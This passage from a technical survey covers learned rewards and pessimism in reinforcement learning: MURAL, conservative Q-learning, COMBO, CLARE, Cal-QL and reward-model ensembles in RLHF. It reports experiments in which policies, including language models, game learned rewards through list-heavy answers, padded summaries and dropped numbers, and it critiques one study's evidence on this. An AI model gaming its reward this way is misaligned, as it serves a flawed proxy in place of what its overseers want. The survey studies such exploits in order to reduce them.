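Refitting a network twice for every state is too slow for reinforcement learning, and took 15 to 21 seconds per state in the experiments. Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, had already proposed a faster approximation based on a probability distribution over the network's weights.

MURAL uses meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new problems. The researchers sampled visited states and made two practice problems from each, one with the state added as a success and one with it added as a failure. They then trained starting weights from which a single gradient step, one small adjustment of the weights, comes close to solving any such problem. Scoring a new state takes one gradient step for each label, success and failure.

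This cut the time per state to about 0.009 seconds. A training round of 1,000 steps in the maze took 39 seconds, compared with an estimated 4 hours and 13 minutes for full refitting and 24 seconds for an ordinary classifier. The single step performed much worse without the meta-training.

One state added to 2,048 others would also appear in only one of every 64 batches of 32. The researchers therefore put it in every batch with a reduced weight, and gave extra weight to states near it.

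### Navigation and manipulation results

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks. Three were mazes, one of which a four-legged robot had to navigate. In three others, a robot arm had to push a puck, open a door or lift a ball, and in the last, a multi-fingered hand had to move an object across a table. Each task came with 150 success examples, and the researchers ran each method five times.

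MURAL did better than VICE on every task. It also matched or beat a hand-designed reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. In the ball-lifting task, MURAL's reward rose smoothly towards the target height even when the robot had never raised the ball that far, while VICE's classifier had a sharp boundary.

To test whether novelty alone explained the gains, the researchers added a separate novelty bonus to VICE. In the mazes, they based it on exact visit counts. For the arm, they used random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network; a large prediction error suggests that a state is unfamiliar. MURAL outperformed both combinations. It also did much better than a version that computed the CNML score from visited states alone and added it to an ordinary classifier's reward. These comparisons are good evidence that the success examples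 guided the exploration. By the end of training in a maze, MURAL had visited only about 70% of the states, largely leaving out those that led away from the goal.

Final distance to the goal would have been a misleading measure here. Several other methods seemed to make progress by that measure, but their success rates showed that they were often stuck in dead ends.

The classifiers received measurements such as positions and joint angles instead of camera images, and for the hand task they received only the object's position. The experiments therefore support MURAL as a method of exploration but do not test whether it resists visual exploits.

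### What optimism costs

The classifier scores an unseen state at 1/2 because it has no evidence about whether the state is good. In the earlier example, A is the demonstrated solution, B is an exploit and C is a better solution that nobody demonstrated. If all ten success examples show A, a classifier with separate parameters for each state starts A at 0.92 and the other two at 0.5. If the policy then tries B and C nine times each, both scores fall to 1/11. Optimism about unseen states encourages the policy to try C, but the policy then abandons C along with B unless something else reveals that C is good.

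Li and colleagues supplied that information in a two-sided maze. The success examples showed goals on the left, but the right side had reward regions closer to the start, which the agent could discover only by reaching them. VICE went left and got stuck, while MURAL explored both sides, found the hidden rewards and then concentrated on them.

A physical robot may break something when it visits an unseen state, and under the simple formula that state's score drops to 0.05 only after 18 visits. Freezing the classifier and training a new policy on it would also be risky, because regions that the first policy never visited could still score around 1/2.

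Wide exploration can harm learning even when the reward is bounded. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, 2024) trained robot arms from success examples, adding practice tasks such as reaching and grasping to broaden their experience. The broader experience inflated the estimated values, and performance on a set of simulated arm tasks deteriorated as training went on. The researchers then penalised any value above the average value of the success examples, since no state should be worth more than success. This stopped the deterioration without penalising unfamiliar states as such. A physical arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200. A separate novelty bonus did not improve results in their simulations, perhaps because it drew the policy away from the task.

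### Scoring unseen states low

A pessimistic prior would do the opposite of MURAL's and make unvisited states unattractive. Suppose the designers add one imaginary success and 99 imaginary failures to each state's record. An unvisited state then scores 0.01, and nine visits lower its score only to about 0.009. The policy has almost no reason to explore, but it also isn't drawn towards states whose true reward is unknown.

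The better prior depends on whether the learner can still correct its mistakes. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a bonus where several reward models disagree, because a teacher can judge the resulting behaviour and improve the models. Pessimistic ensembles subtract this disagreement from the reward instead. In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023), wheeled robots collecting data seek out states where their models of motion disagree, and avoid such states once deployed.

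*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) shows how caution can help. A designer writes a reward for a grid world without lava, and the robot then has to act in a world that contains it. The robot treats the written reward as uncertain evidence of what the designer wants and plans to avoid risk, so it stays off the lava. But in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a cautious planner that was still unsure of the true reward took very safe routes and earned much less reward.

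Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turned a novelty bonus into a penalty for language models. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a frozen reward model picked the best. The researchers trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error from the reward.

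On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy was 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of harder problems, accuracy with 512 answers was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalty, and 22.1% when the researchers ignored the reward and picked the most familiar answer. Familiarity worked better than the reward there because the reward model was so unreliable. The penalty also favours answers in the usual format, so it could reject a correct answer written in an unusual way.

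### Uncertainty-aware success classifiers since MURAL

*Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) later used CNML to choose practice goals. In its method, OUTPACE, an agent practises reaching uncertain states before it attempts the final goal. Cho, Lee and Kim found that numerical errors sometimes made CNML mark states near the start, or at the edges of explored regions, as uncertain, so they also favoured states that take many steps to reach. They reported that the meta-learning made scoring slow.

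In *Diversify & Conquer* (2023), the same researchers, Cho, Lee and Kim, replaced CNML with a set of classifiers. Their method, D2C, trains the classifiers to fit the success examples and visited states but to make independent predictions on states drawn at random from the whole space. The average prediction is near 0 for visited states, near 1 for goals, and in between where the classifiers disagree. This average still rewards exploration but takes only one pass through a network to compute. D2C requires known limits on the state space, and the researchers expected it to be hard to extend to images.

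Two robot systems from 2026 instead withhold reward when the classifier is unsure. *PAKT* gives a reward of 1 only when its success classifier's score exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise. *VLAW* uses a vision-language model to judge videos of a robot's attempts. Asking the model for a yes or no produced too many false successes, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as successful only when the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. Under either rule, a state that scored 1/2 because it was unfamiliar would earn nothing. These systems need less help with exploration because *PAKT* starts from human guidance and *VLAW* from a pretrained policy.

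A threshold cannot remove errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues also tested Robometer's published training recipe, which ends an attempt and counts it as successful once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On one set of recorded attempts, 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer passed this threshold, compared with 73% of the real successes.

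## Conservative Q-learning: lowering values outside the data, and the cost when learning resumes

MURAL can be optimistic about unseen states because the agent visits them and learns their value. An offline reinforcement learning agent cannot do this because it has only a fixed dataset. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares this situation to that of economists, who usually cannot rerun the events that produced their data.

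Most offline methods learn a Q-value, Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In most of this research the recorded rewards are correct, and the policy exploits errors in the learned Q-values. The results therefore apply to learned rewards mainly by analogy. Two studies are closer to the learned-reward case, because one learns the reward and the other deliberately corrupts it.

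### How one wrong value spreads

Training moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

r + γ × Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is the discount factor. The state s′ is in the data, but the action a′ may not be. If nobody ever tried a′ in that state, its Q-value is a guess, and the policy favours actions whose guesses are high.

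Suppose the record shows a robot passing through states 1, 2 and 3 and then earning a reward of 1. In state 3, the network wrongly gives an untried action a value of 10, so the policy selects it. With γ at 0.99, the target for the recorded action in state 2 becomes 9.9, and the target in state 1 becomes 9.8. The correct values are 0.99 and 0.98. This one error makes the route look ten times as valuable as it is, even though every recorded reward is right. An agent that could act would try the action and correct the estimate.

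### Lowering the policy's actions and raising the recorded ones

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, chooses Q to minimise

α × [mean Q of the policy's actions − mean Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × [mean squared gap between Q and its target].

Both means in the first bracket are taken over recorded states only. The objective is the general one with values in place of rewards, except that α sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger α means more pessimism. A common version replaces the first mean with a soft maximum over all actions, log Σ exp(Q), so the penalty falls mostly on the actions with the highest current values.

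If the learner keeps a separate value for each action, the minimum has a simple form:

Q(a) = target − α × [π(a)/b(a) − 1],

where π(a) is the probability that the policy takes the action and b(a) is the action's share of the data in that state. The table applies this to one state with three actions and α at 0.5. Action B looks good because its few recorded attempts happened to turn out well.

| Action | Share of data | True value | Target | Policy's choice | CQL value |
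|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1.44 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 3 | 80% | −0.5 |
| C | 10% | 2 | 2 | 10% | 2 |

The penalty removes B's advantage and leaves C with the highest value. But if the policy then switches to taking C 80% of the time and B 10%, the value of C falls to −1.5 and that of B returns to 3. The policy reaches a balance when it takes A 32% of the time, B 44% and C 24%, for a mean true value of 0.80. With α at 5, the balance is 75%, 13% and 11%, and the mean true value is 0.98. The policy that collected the data earns 1.0, and a policy trained without the penalty always takes B and earns 0. Here the penalty suppresses the exploit by moving the policy back towards the recorded mix of actions, which also gives up most of the benefit of C.

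### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, then with high probability the mean CQL value of the policy's actions is no higher than their true mean value. In the table, the CQL mean is −0.06 and the true mean is 0.3.

The bound does not apply to each action separately. A's estimated value of 1.44 is above its true value of 1 because the objective raises the values of actions that are common in the data. Without this upward push, the bound holds for every action, but the estimates become much too low. On one dataset, the policy's estimated value was 7 below the truth with the push and 157 below without it.

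The α needed for the guarantee also grows as the policy approaches the data, because the average penalty shrinks towards zero. At the equilibrium for α = 0.5, all three actions have a CQL value of 1.3 but the policy earns only 0.80, so the bound fails. The proofs cover separate values for each action, linear models and some simplified neural networks, but not deep networks in general. The bound also applies only to return under the reward in the data, so if that reward is learned and wrong, a low estimate of the learned return can still be far above the true return.

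In practice, the penalty made a very large difference. The next table shows the estimated value minus the true value for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The comparison method takes the lowest estimate from several Q-networks, a standard precaution against overestimation.

| Source of the data | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partly trained policy | 26 trillion | 885,000 | −7 |
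| Several policies | 15 million | 2,470 | −11 |
| A partly trained policy and an expert | 3.7 million | 24,050 | −43 |

CQL also performed well on D4RL, a set of standard offline datasets on which an expert scores about 100. When the data mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 110.5 on Hopper and 91.1 on a two-legged walker, while the best of the other methods scored 11.1 and 2.7. When a single policy produced the data, CQL only roughly matched the best earlier methods.

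Kumar and colleagues also proved that, with a large enough α, CQL overestimates how much better the recorded actions are than the ones it penalises. This keeps the policy away from actions whose values are badly estimated, but it also discourages good actions that are rare in the data. A policy that always takes an expert action incurs a penalty of α if that action makes up half the data in a state, and 99α if it makes up 1%. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported a consistent result on two locomotion tasks, where CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose.

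### Penalising states visited inside a learned model

CQL trains only on recorded states, so it learns nothing about where a new policy might lead. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, addressed this with a dynamics model, a network trained on the data to predict the next state and the reward. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Start from recorded states and run the current policy inside the model for a few steps.
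2. Lower the Q-values of the simulated states and actions, raise those of the recorded ones, and fit Q to a mixture of both kinds of data.
3. Improve the policy against these Q-values.

The penalty therefore falls on the policy's own visited states, as in GAIL and VICE, although the visits are imaginary. With separate values for each state-action pair, each update subtracts

β × (p − q)/m,

where p is the pair's share of the simulated visits, q is its share of the recorded data, m is its share of the mixture, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the mixture is half recorded and half simulated by the same policy. A pair that makes up 4% of the simulated visits and none of the data has an m of 2%, so the penalty is 2β. No pair can receive more than that in one update, however unfamiliar it is. CQL's formula has no such limit, since π(a)/b(a) grows without bound as an action becomes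 rarer in the data.

*MOPO* (2020) also trains a policy inside a learned model, but it penalises uncertainty by replacing the reward r with r − λ × u, where u estimates the model's error for that state and action. Its main theorem implies that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where u is small. In principle, this penalises competent behaviour less than COMBO does, because the policy can go anywhere the model is accurate, even where data are rare.

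That advantage depends on a good estimate of the model's error. *MOPO* uses several networks, each of which predicts its own variance, and takes the largest variance as its estimate. Yu and colleagues compared this estimate with the model's actual errors on two tasks and found that it predicted them poorly.

They then tested the methods on tasks that the data-collecting policies had not been trained to do. The data for jumping, for example, came from a robot learning to run, and the researchers replaced the recorded rewards with rewards for height. The figures are mean returns over six training runs, or mean success rates for the door task.

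| Task | Best recorded episode | CQL | MOPO | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, from running data | 1,809 | 741 | 4,017 | 5,309 |
| Run at an angle, from data on running forward | 2,312 | 2,473 | 2,531 | 2,777 |
| Close a door, mainly from data on opening it | 100% | 36.7% | 65.8% | 98.3% |

On the jumping task, COMBO scored almost three times as high as the best recorded episode, so a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour doesn't have to limit the policy to the behaviour in the data. CQL scored lower than that episode. Its stricter penalty may be part of the reason, but it also lacked the simulated experience that COMBO and *MOPO* used.

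On D4RL, COMBO had the highest score of any offline reinforcement learning method on 9 of 12 datasets, although behavioural cloning scored slightly higher on one of those nine. Uncertainty penalties are still used despite the weakness that Yu and colleagues found. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines *MOPO*'s penalty with a different policy-training algorithm and applies the combination to physical robots.

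### A conservative reward learned from demonstrations

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to a learned reward. It starts with a small set of expert demonstrations and a set of lower-quality recordings, but no true reward. It trains a dynamics model on all the recordings, then alternates between improving the policy inside the model and updating the reward. Each update lowers the reward on states the policy visits in the model and raises it on the expert's data, much as GAIL would inside a learned model.

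CLARE also moves the upward push away from data where the dynamics model is unreliable. It counts an example as reliable if the model's estimated error there is below a threshold. Suppose there are 10,000 expert examples and 10,000 others, and the model is unreliable on 2,000 of the expert ones. CLARE takes the upward push from those 2,000 and spreads it evenly over all the reliable examples from both sets. Some expert behaviour gets no special reward because a policy that attempted it inside the model might learn from false predictions.

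The researchers tested CLARE on four simulated locomotion tasks with 10,000 examples in total and averaged the results over seven training runs. With half expert and half random data, its return on the two-legged walker was 2,874, compared with 257 for the best competing method. With expert data alone, it almost matched the expert on the walker (4,991 against 5,010) but achieved less than half of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah, a running robot (4,975 against 10,749).

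One competing method trained its policy with COMBO but learned the reward without CLARE's changes. Its returns were close to zero on most tasks, which suggests that pessimistic values cannot make up for a badly extrapolated reward. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward penalty, because CLARE also trained the policy to imitate some recorded actions.

Stricter thresholds improved performance overall, though the effect varied between tasks. Yue and colleagues then used the finished reward to train a policy in the real simulator instead of the learned model. Training was more stable than with the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward's penalties on risky behaviour. This is encouraging for designers who want to reuse a conservative reward, but Yue and colleagues did not look for ways a policy could exploit it.

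### Good policies from wrong rewards

If pessimism keeps a policy close to good data, the reward may hardly matter. Li, Misra and colleagues tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods, including CQL and the adversarial method of Cheng and colleagues.

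On Hopper, agents trained by Cheng and colleagues' method on these wrong rewards often did much better than both behavioural cloning and the policy that collected the data, and sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. The agents trained on wrong rewards also stayed upright for longer, although none of those rewards encouraged them to.

Li and colleagues' explanation has two parts. A pessimistic method gives a very low value to anything outside the data, so the policy learns to stay within the data for as long as possible. Suppose every reward is zero, the value of leaving the data is −100, and the discount factor is 0.99. A route that leaves the data after 100 steps is worth −37 at the start, while one that leaves after 500 steps is worth −0.7. The agent therefore prefers the longer route, even though the rewards contain no information about the task.

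The other part is that recordings stop when Hopper falls. The long recordings are therefore the ones in which it moved well, so a policy that stays within the data avoids falling. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing a key and lava. Recordings end early if the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while behavioural cloning failed.

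The effect weakened or disappeared when the data lacked this pattern:

- In Half-Cheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs. Agents trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than the policy that had collected the data.
- Where the Half-Cheetah data mixed mediocre and expert runs, performance fell as the reward became less accurate, because the agent could stay within the data by copying either.
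- Where Hopper and walker data came from many different policies, wrong rewards generally led to worse results than the true reward.
- Expert data worked well with wrong rewards even when all recordings had the same length, since staying within the data meant copying an expert.

CQL was less robust to wrong rewards than the method of Cheng and colleagues, and it did particularly badly on the walker task.

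Pessimism can protect a policy from a badly wrong learned reward if nearly everything in the data is acceptable. It does not protect against an exploit that appears in the data, because the policy can pursue it without leaving the data. Collecting more varied data usually makes a learned reward more accurate, but it can also weaken this protection by giving the policy more bad behaviour to choose from. Li and colleagues also warn that if the data are biased against the behaviour the designers want, even a correct reward may not produce it.

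The study also suggests that some of CQL and COMBO's benchmark success on Hopper and the walker may come from the way the recordings end, rather than from better use of the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control to separate the two effects.

### Why performance drops when learning resumes

Designers often train a policy offline and then let it continue learning by trial and error. Pessimistic values can make the policy worse at the start of this second stage. Suppose the offline policy's true return is 50, but its estimated value is 10. The agent tries a poor action with a true return of 20. The new experience raises that action's estimate towards 20, so the action looks better than the policy's usual behaviour, and training shifts the policy towards it. The agent recovers only after enough experience has corrected the old estimates.

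Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed this with CQL on a task where a robot arm picks up a ball and places it in a bowl. When online learning began, the success rate fell sharply while the average Q-value jumped. Performance recovered while the Q-values rose to a realistic level.

Their remedy is a floor under the penalty. In CQL's objective, they replace the Q-value of the policy's action with

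max(Q(s, a), V(s)),

where V(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. Once Q falls below V, lowering it further no longer reduces the loss, so the penalty stops. The recorded returns provide an estimate of V, and the change takes one line of code. If the reference policy's return in the example is 30, the offline policy's estimate stays at about 30 or above, and an action worth 20 no longer looks attractive.

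The floor would also weaken the penalty in the three-action example. The data-collecting policy earns 1.0 there, so the values of B and C would not fall below about 1.0, whereas under CQL they fell to −0.5 and −1.5. Ablett and colleagues instead put a ceiling on values, to stop the policy from exploiting overestimates.

Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on 11 tasks, including mazes, a simulated kitchen and a five-fingered hand. Scores are out of 100. Regret, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average shortfall from the best possible performance during online learning.

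| Method | Score before online learning | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then no penalty online | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

CQL's worst case was a task in which the hand had to turn a pen, where its score fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. On the ball task, CQL finished at 97 and Cal-QL at 99, so excessive pessimism there mostly slowed learning. Removing the penalty altogether when online learning began was worse than keeping it, which suggests that the agents still needed some protection from overestimates.

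Cal-QL's advantage over CQL depended on how varied the data was. In a maze where all the recordings followed one route, CQL's performance dropped and did not recover, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With varied recordings of a similar maze, the two methods performed about equally because CQL's values were already realistic. Narrow data made the transition to online learning harder here, although it made a policy more robust to wrong rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments.

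### Does offline caution increase reward hacking?

The rewards in the Cal-QL experiments were correct, so the drop was a loss of competence, not reward hacking. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for a more direct link to reward hacking in a language model. They reported that the more cautiously they trained the model offline, the more it exploited a learned reward afterwards.

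They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B by direct preference optimisation on general preference data, varying how strongly training held each copy to the original model (settings of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379). This kind of conservatism constrains the policy, as a KL penalty does, rather than lowering learned values. They then trained each copy online on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the average score of three small reward models as its reward. They used the share of correct final answers as the true reward.

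Hacking was measured as the learned reward divided by its starting value, minus the true accuracy divided by its starting value, summed over the periods when this difference was positive. The total rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, so the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between conservatism and hacking was 1.0.

With only three settings, that correlation is weak evidence. Three values can be ordered in six ways, so a perfect upward trend would occur by chance one time in six. The researchers describe a single run at each setting and report neither the number of random seeds nor error bars, so the differences could reflect ordinary variation between runs.

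The measure of hacking is also unreliable. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning that true accuracy had grown more than the learned reward relative to their starting values, and the totals exclude those periods. For the least conservative copy, the gap reached about −3 million. A ratio can only become that large if one of the starting values was almost zero, in which case the three totals are not on a common scale.

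Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training makes the model's answers less varied, that the reward models disagree more about such answers, and that online training exploits the disagreement. Disagreement did rise with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.09. But entropy, which measures the variety of the model's word choices, was nearly the same for all three copies, at 0.81 to 0.82. During online training, entropy rose slightly for the most conservative copy and fell slightly for the least conservative one. The mathematical argument in the paper's appendix also shows that entropy rises with conservatism, which contradicts the claim that answers become less varied.

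The same setting also controlled the penalty for drifting during online training, so the three copies differed in both stages. The results therefore cannot show that the offline stage was responsible. Sahoo and colleagues call for more settings, model families and tasks. A convincing test would also hold the online penalty fixed, vary only the offline conservatism, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

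## Reward-model ensembles: lowering the reward where models disagree

Sahoo and colleagues measured how much reward models disagree. Designers can also use this disagreement as a warning and lower the reward where it is large.

A preference-trained reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Many versions of the network fit the same preference pairs about equally well but score new responses differently. Designers can therefore train several versions (an ensemble) with different random seeds and use the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty.

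### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one reward:

- **Mean:** take the average score. A single model that greatly overestimates a response can still make it attractive.
- **Worst case:** take the lowest score. The policy can exploit an error only if every model overestimates the response.
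- **Mean minus variance:** subtract λ times the variance of the scores from their average, where λ sets the caution.

The table applies the rules to the scores of three models, with λ at 0.1.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Disputed | 5, 5, −4 | 2 | −4 | 0.2 |
| Shared error | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The disputed response may be an exploit that only the third model detects, or a good but unusual answer that only the third model scores too low. The scores are the same either way, so both cautious rules penalise the good answer as heavily as the exploit.

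The models' scores also need a common zero point. Preference data determine only the difference between two scores, so one model might score a pair of answers 10 and 8 while another scores them 0 and −2. The two models agree about the pair, but the lowest score for each answer comes from the second model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

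### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula:

effective reward = −β × log(mean of exp(−r/β)),

where the mean runs over the scores r of the different models. In this formula, a smaller β means more pessimism.

The formula describes an adversary that weights the models to minimise their average reward plus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights. The best weights are proportional to exp(−r/β). For the disputed response with β at 10, the model that scored −4 gets a weight of 55% and the others 22% each. The weighted average is then 0.04 and the penalty is 1.00, so the effective reward is 1.04.

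The next table shows how the effective reward of the disputed response changes with β. The last column uses λ = 1/(2β), the value at which the variance rule best matches the formula.

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 1 | −2.90 | −7 |
| 0.1 | −3.89 | −88 |

As β grows, the adversary can change less, and the effective reward approaches the mean of 2. As β approaches zero, the effective reward approaches the lowest score, −4. The variance rule keeps the first two terms of a series expansion of the formula. It is exact if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, but when β is small its result can fall far below the lowest score any model gave. The agreed response stays at 2 and the shared error at 5 for every β.

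Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, which would leave no separate λ to tune, though they accept that the two need not match. This looks far too strict for the experiments of Coste and colleagues. With a KL weight of 0.01, it gives a λ of 50, whereas Coste and colleagues kept disagreement low with a λ of 0.1. One possible reason, according to Hahami and colleagues, is that a tuned λ may compensate for variances that do not reflect the true uncertainty. With only five models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

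### How far ensembles reduced over-optimisation

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main tests, and used them to improve a policy with 1.4 billion parameters.

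In one test, the policy wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. With clean labels, ensembles improved the final true reward, as measured by the large model, by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. Neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01, which caused no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a KL weight of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly. So in this setting, penalising disagreement did less harm to good behaviour than a strong KL penalty.

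During training on noisy labels, disagreement between the models, measured by the variance of their scores, rose about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20% under the variance rule. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

### Errors that every model shares

All five models in those ensembles started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this made the models' errors too similar. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering requests helpfully, used human preference data. A third, writing factual news summaries, used labels of whether one text supports another.

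The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they often ranked different summaries highest out of 64. Two of the largest models ranked the same summary highest 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining, and 26% if they did not.

The next table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble contains five separately pretrained models. The penalty subtracted in this study is the standard deviation of the scores rather than a multiple of the variance.

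| Reward | Summaries, smallest models | Summaries, largest models | Helpful answers, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Worst case | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Lowering the reward where models disagreed helped slightly with the smallest models but lowered results by up to 2.4 points with the largest. For the largest summary models, an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining reached 87.3% when their rewards were averaged, about halfway between a single model and the more varied ensemble.

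Penalising disagreement also lowered scores in some reinforcement learning runs. With the largest summary models, shared pretraining and a KL weight of 0.03, the larger reward model scored the final policy at 2.09 when it was trained on the ensemble's mean reward, and at 1.76 when it was trained on the mean minus the standard deviation. Each policy was trained roughly to convergence, so the lower score probably reflects lower quality and not just slower learning. Policies trained with separately pretrained ensembles scored 2.00 under both rules.

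Subtracting disagreement did not always protect better than taking the mean alone. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to give helpful answers, using the smallest reward models. Lowering the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the evaluation score from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of five separately pretrained ones, and from 1.70 to 0.64 with that mean minus the standard deviation.

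They then looked for exploits that survived averaging over five separately pretrained models, and found several:

- About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training about half of the policy's answers did.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
- A policy trained to write factually accurate news summaries made them very short and left out numbers.

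Every model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement to penalise. The habit of using lists would also have been hard to predict from the data, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Xu and Denil suspected a similar failure in 2019, when a simulated walker got worse with the lowest score from several reward models as its reward. Researchers can also search for responses on which the models disagree, as Adv-RM does, but this does not reveal errors that all the models share.

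### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

An ensemble of large reward models takes a lot of memory, which can be reduced by sharing most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three final layers, each producing its own score, and the resulting policy performed about as well as with three separate models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable add-ons, resist reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, shared pretraining made reward models' errors more alike, so models that share nearly the whole network are probably even more likely to make the same errors.

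Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did without an ensemble. A reward model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers e, its last-layer embedding, and then computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights come from the preference data, so they are unreliable for kinds of response that are rare there. The estimated uncertainty is

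u = b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where the matrix M records how much the preference data cover each direction of the embedding, and b sets the overall caution.

Suppose e has two coordinates and M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, because the data cover the first coordinate well and the second hardly at all. A response with e = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with e = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. The measure can be high even where every member of an ensemble would make the same error, because it depends on distance from the data and not on disagreement.

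Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, using a 13-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The table shows the correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the gap between learned and true reward during policy training.

| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of one 7-billion model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three 7-billion models | 0.98 | 0.91 |
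| Three 3-billion models | 0.79 | −0.59 |

The last-layer estimate did at least as well as an ensemble three times its size. But uncertainty and the reward gap both tend to grow during training, so they can correlate strongly even if the estimate is poor at identifying individual bad responses.

Their training method, AdvPO, also applies the penalty differently. Subtracting u from each response's reward assumes the worst about every response at once, although no single set of weights may be that bad for all of them. AdvPO instead looks for one set of weights, within the range that the preference data allow, that minimises

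mean r on the policy's responses − mean r on reference responses,

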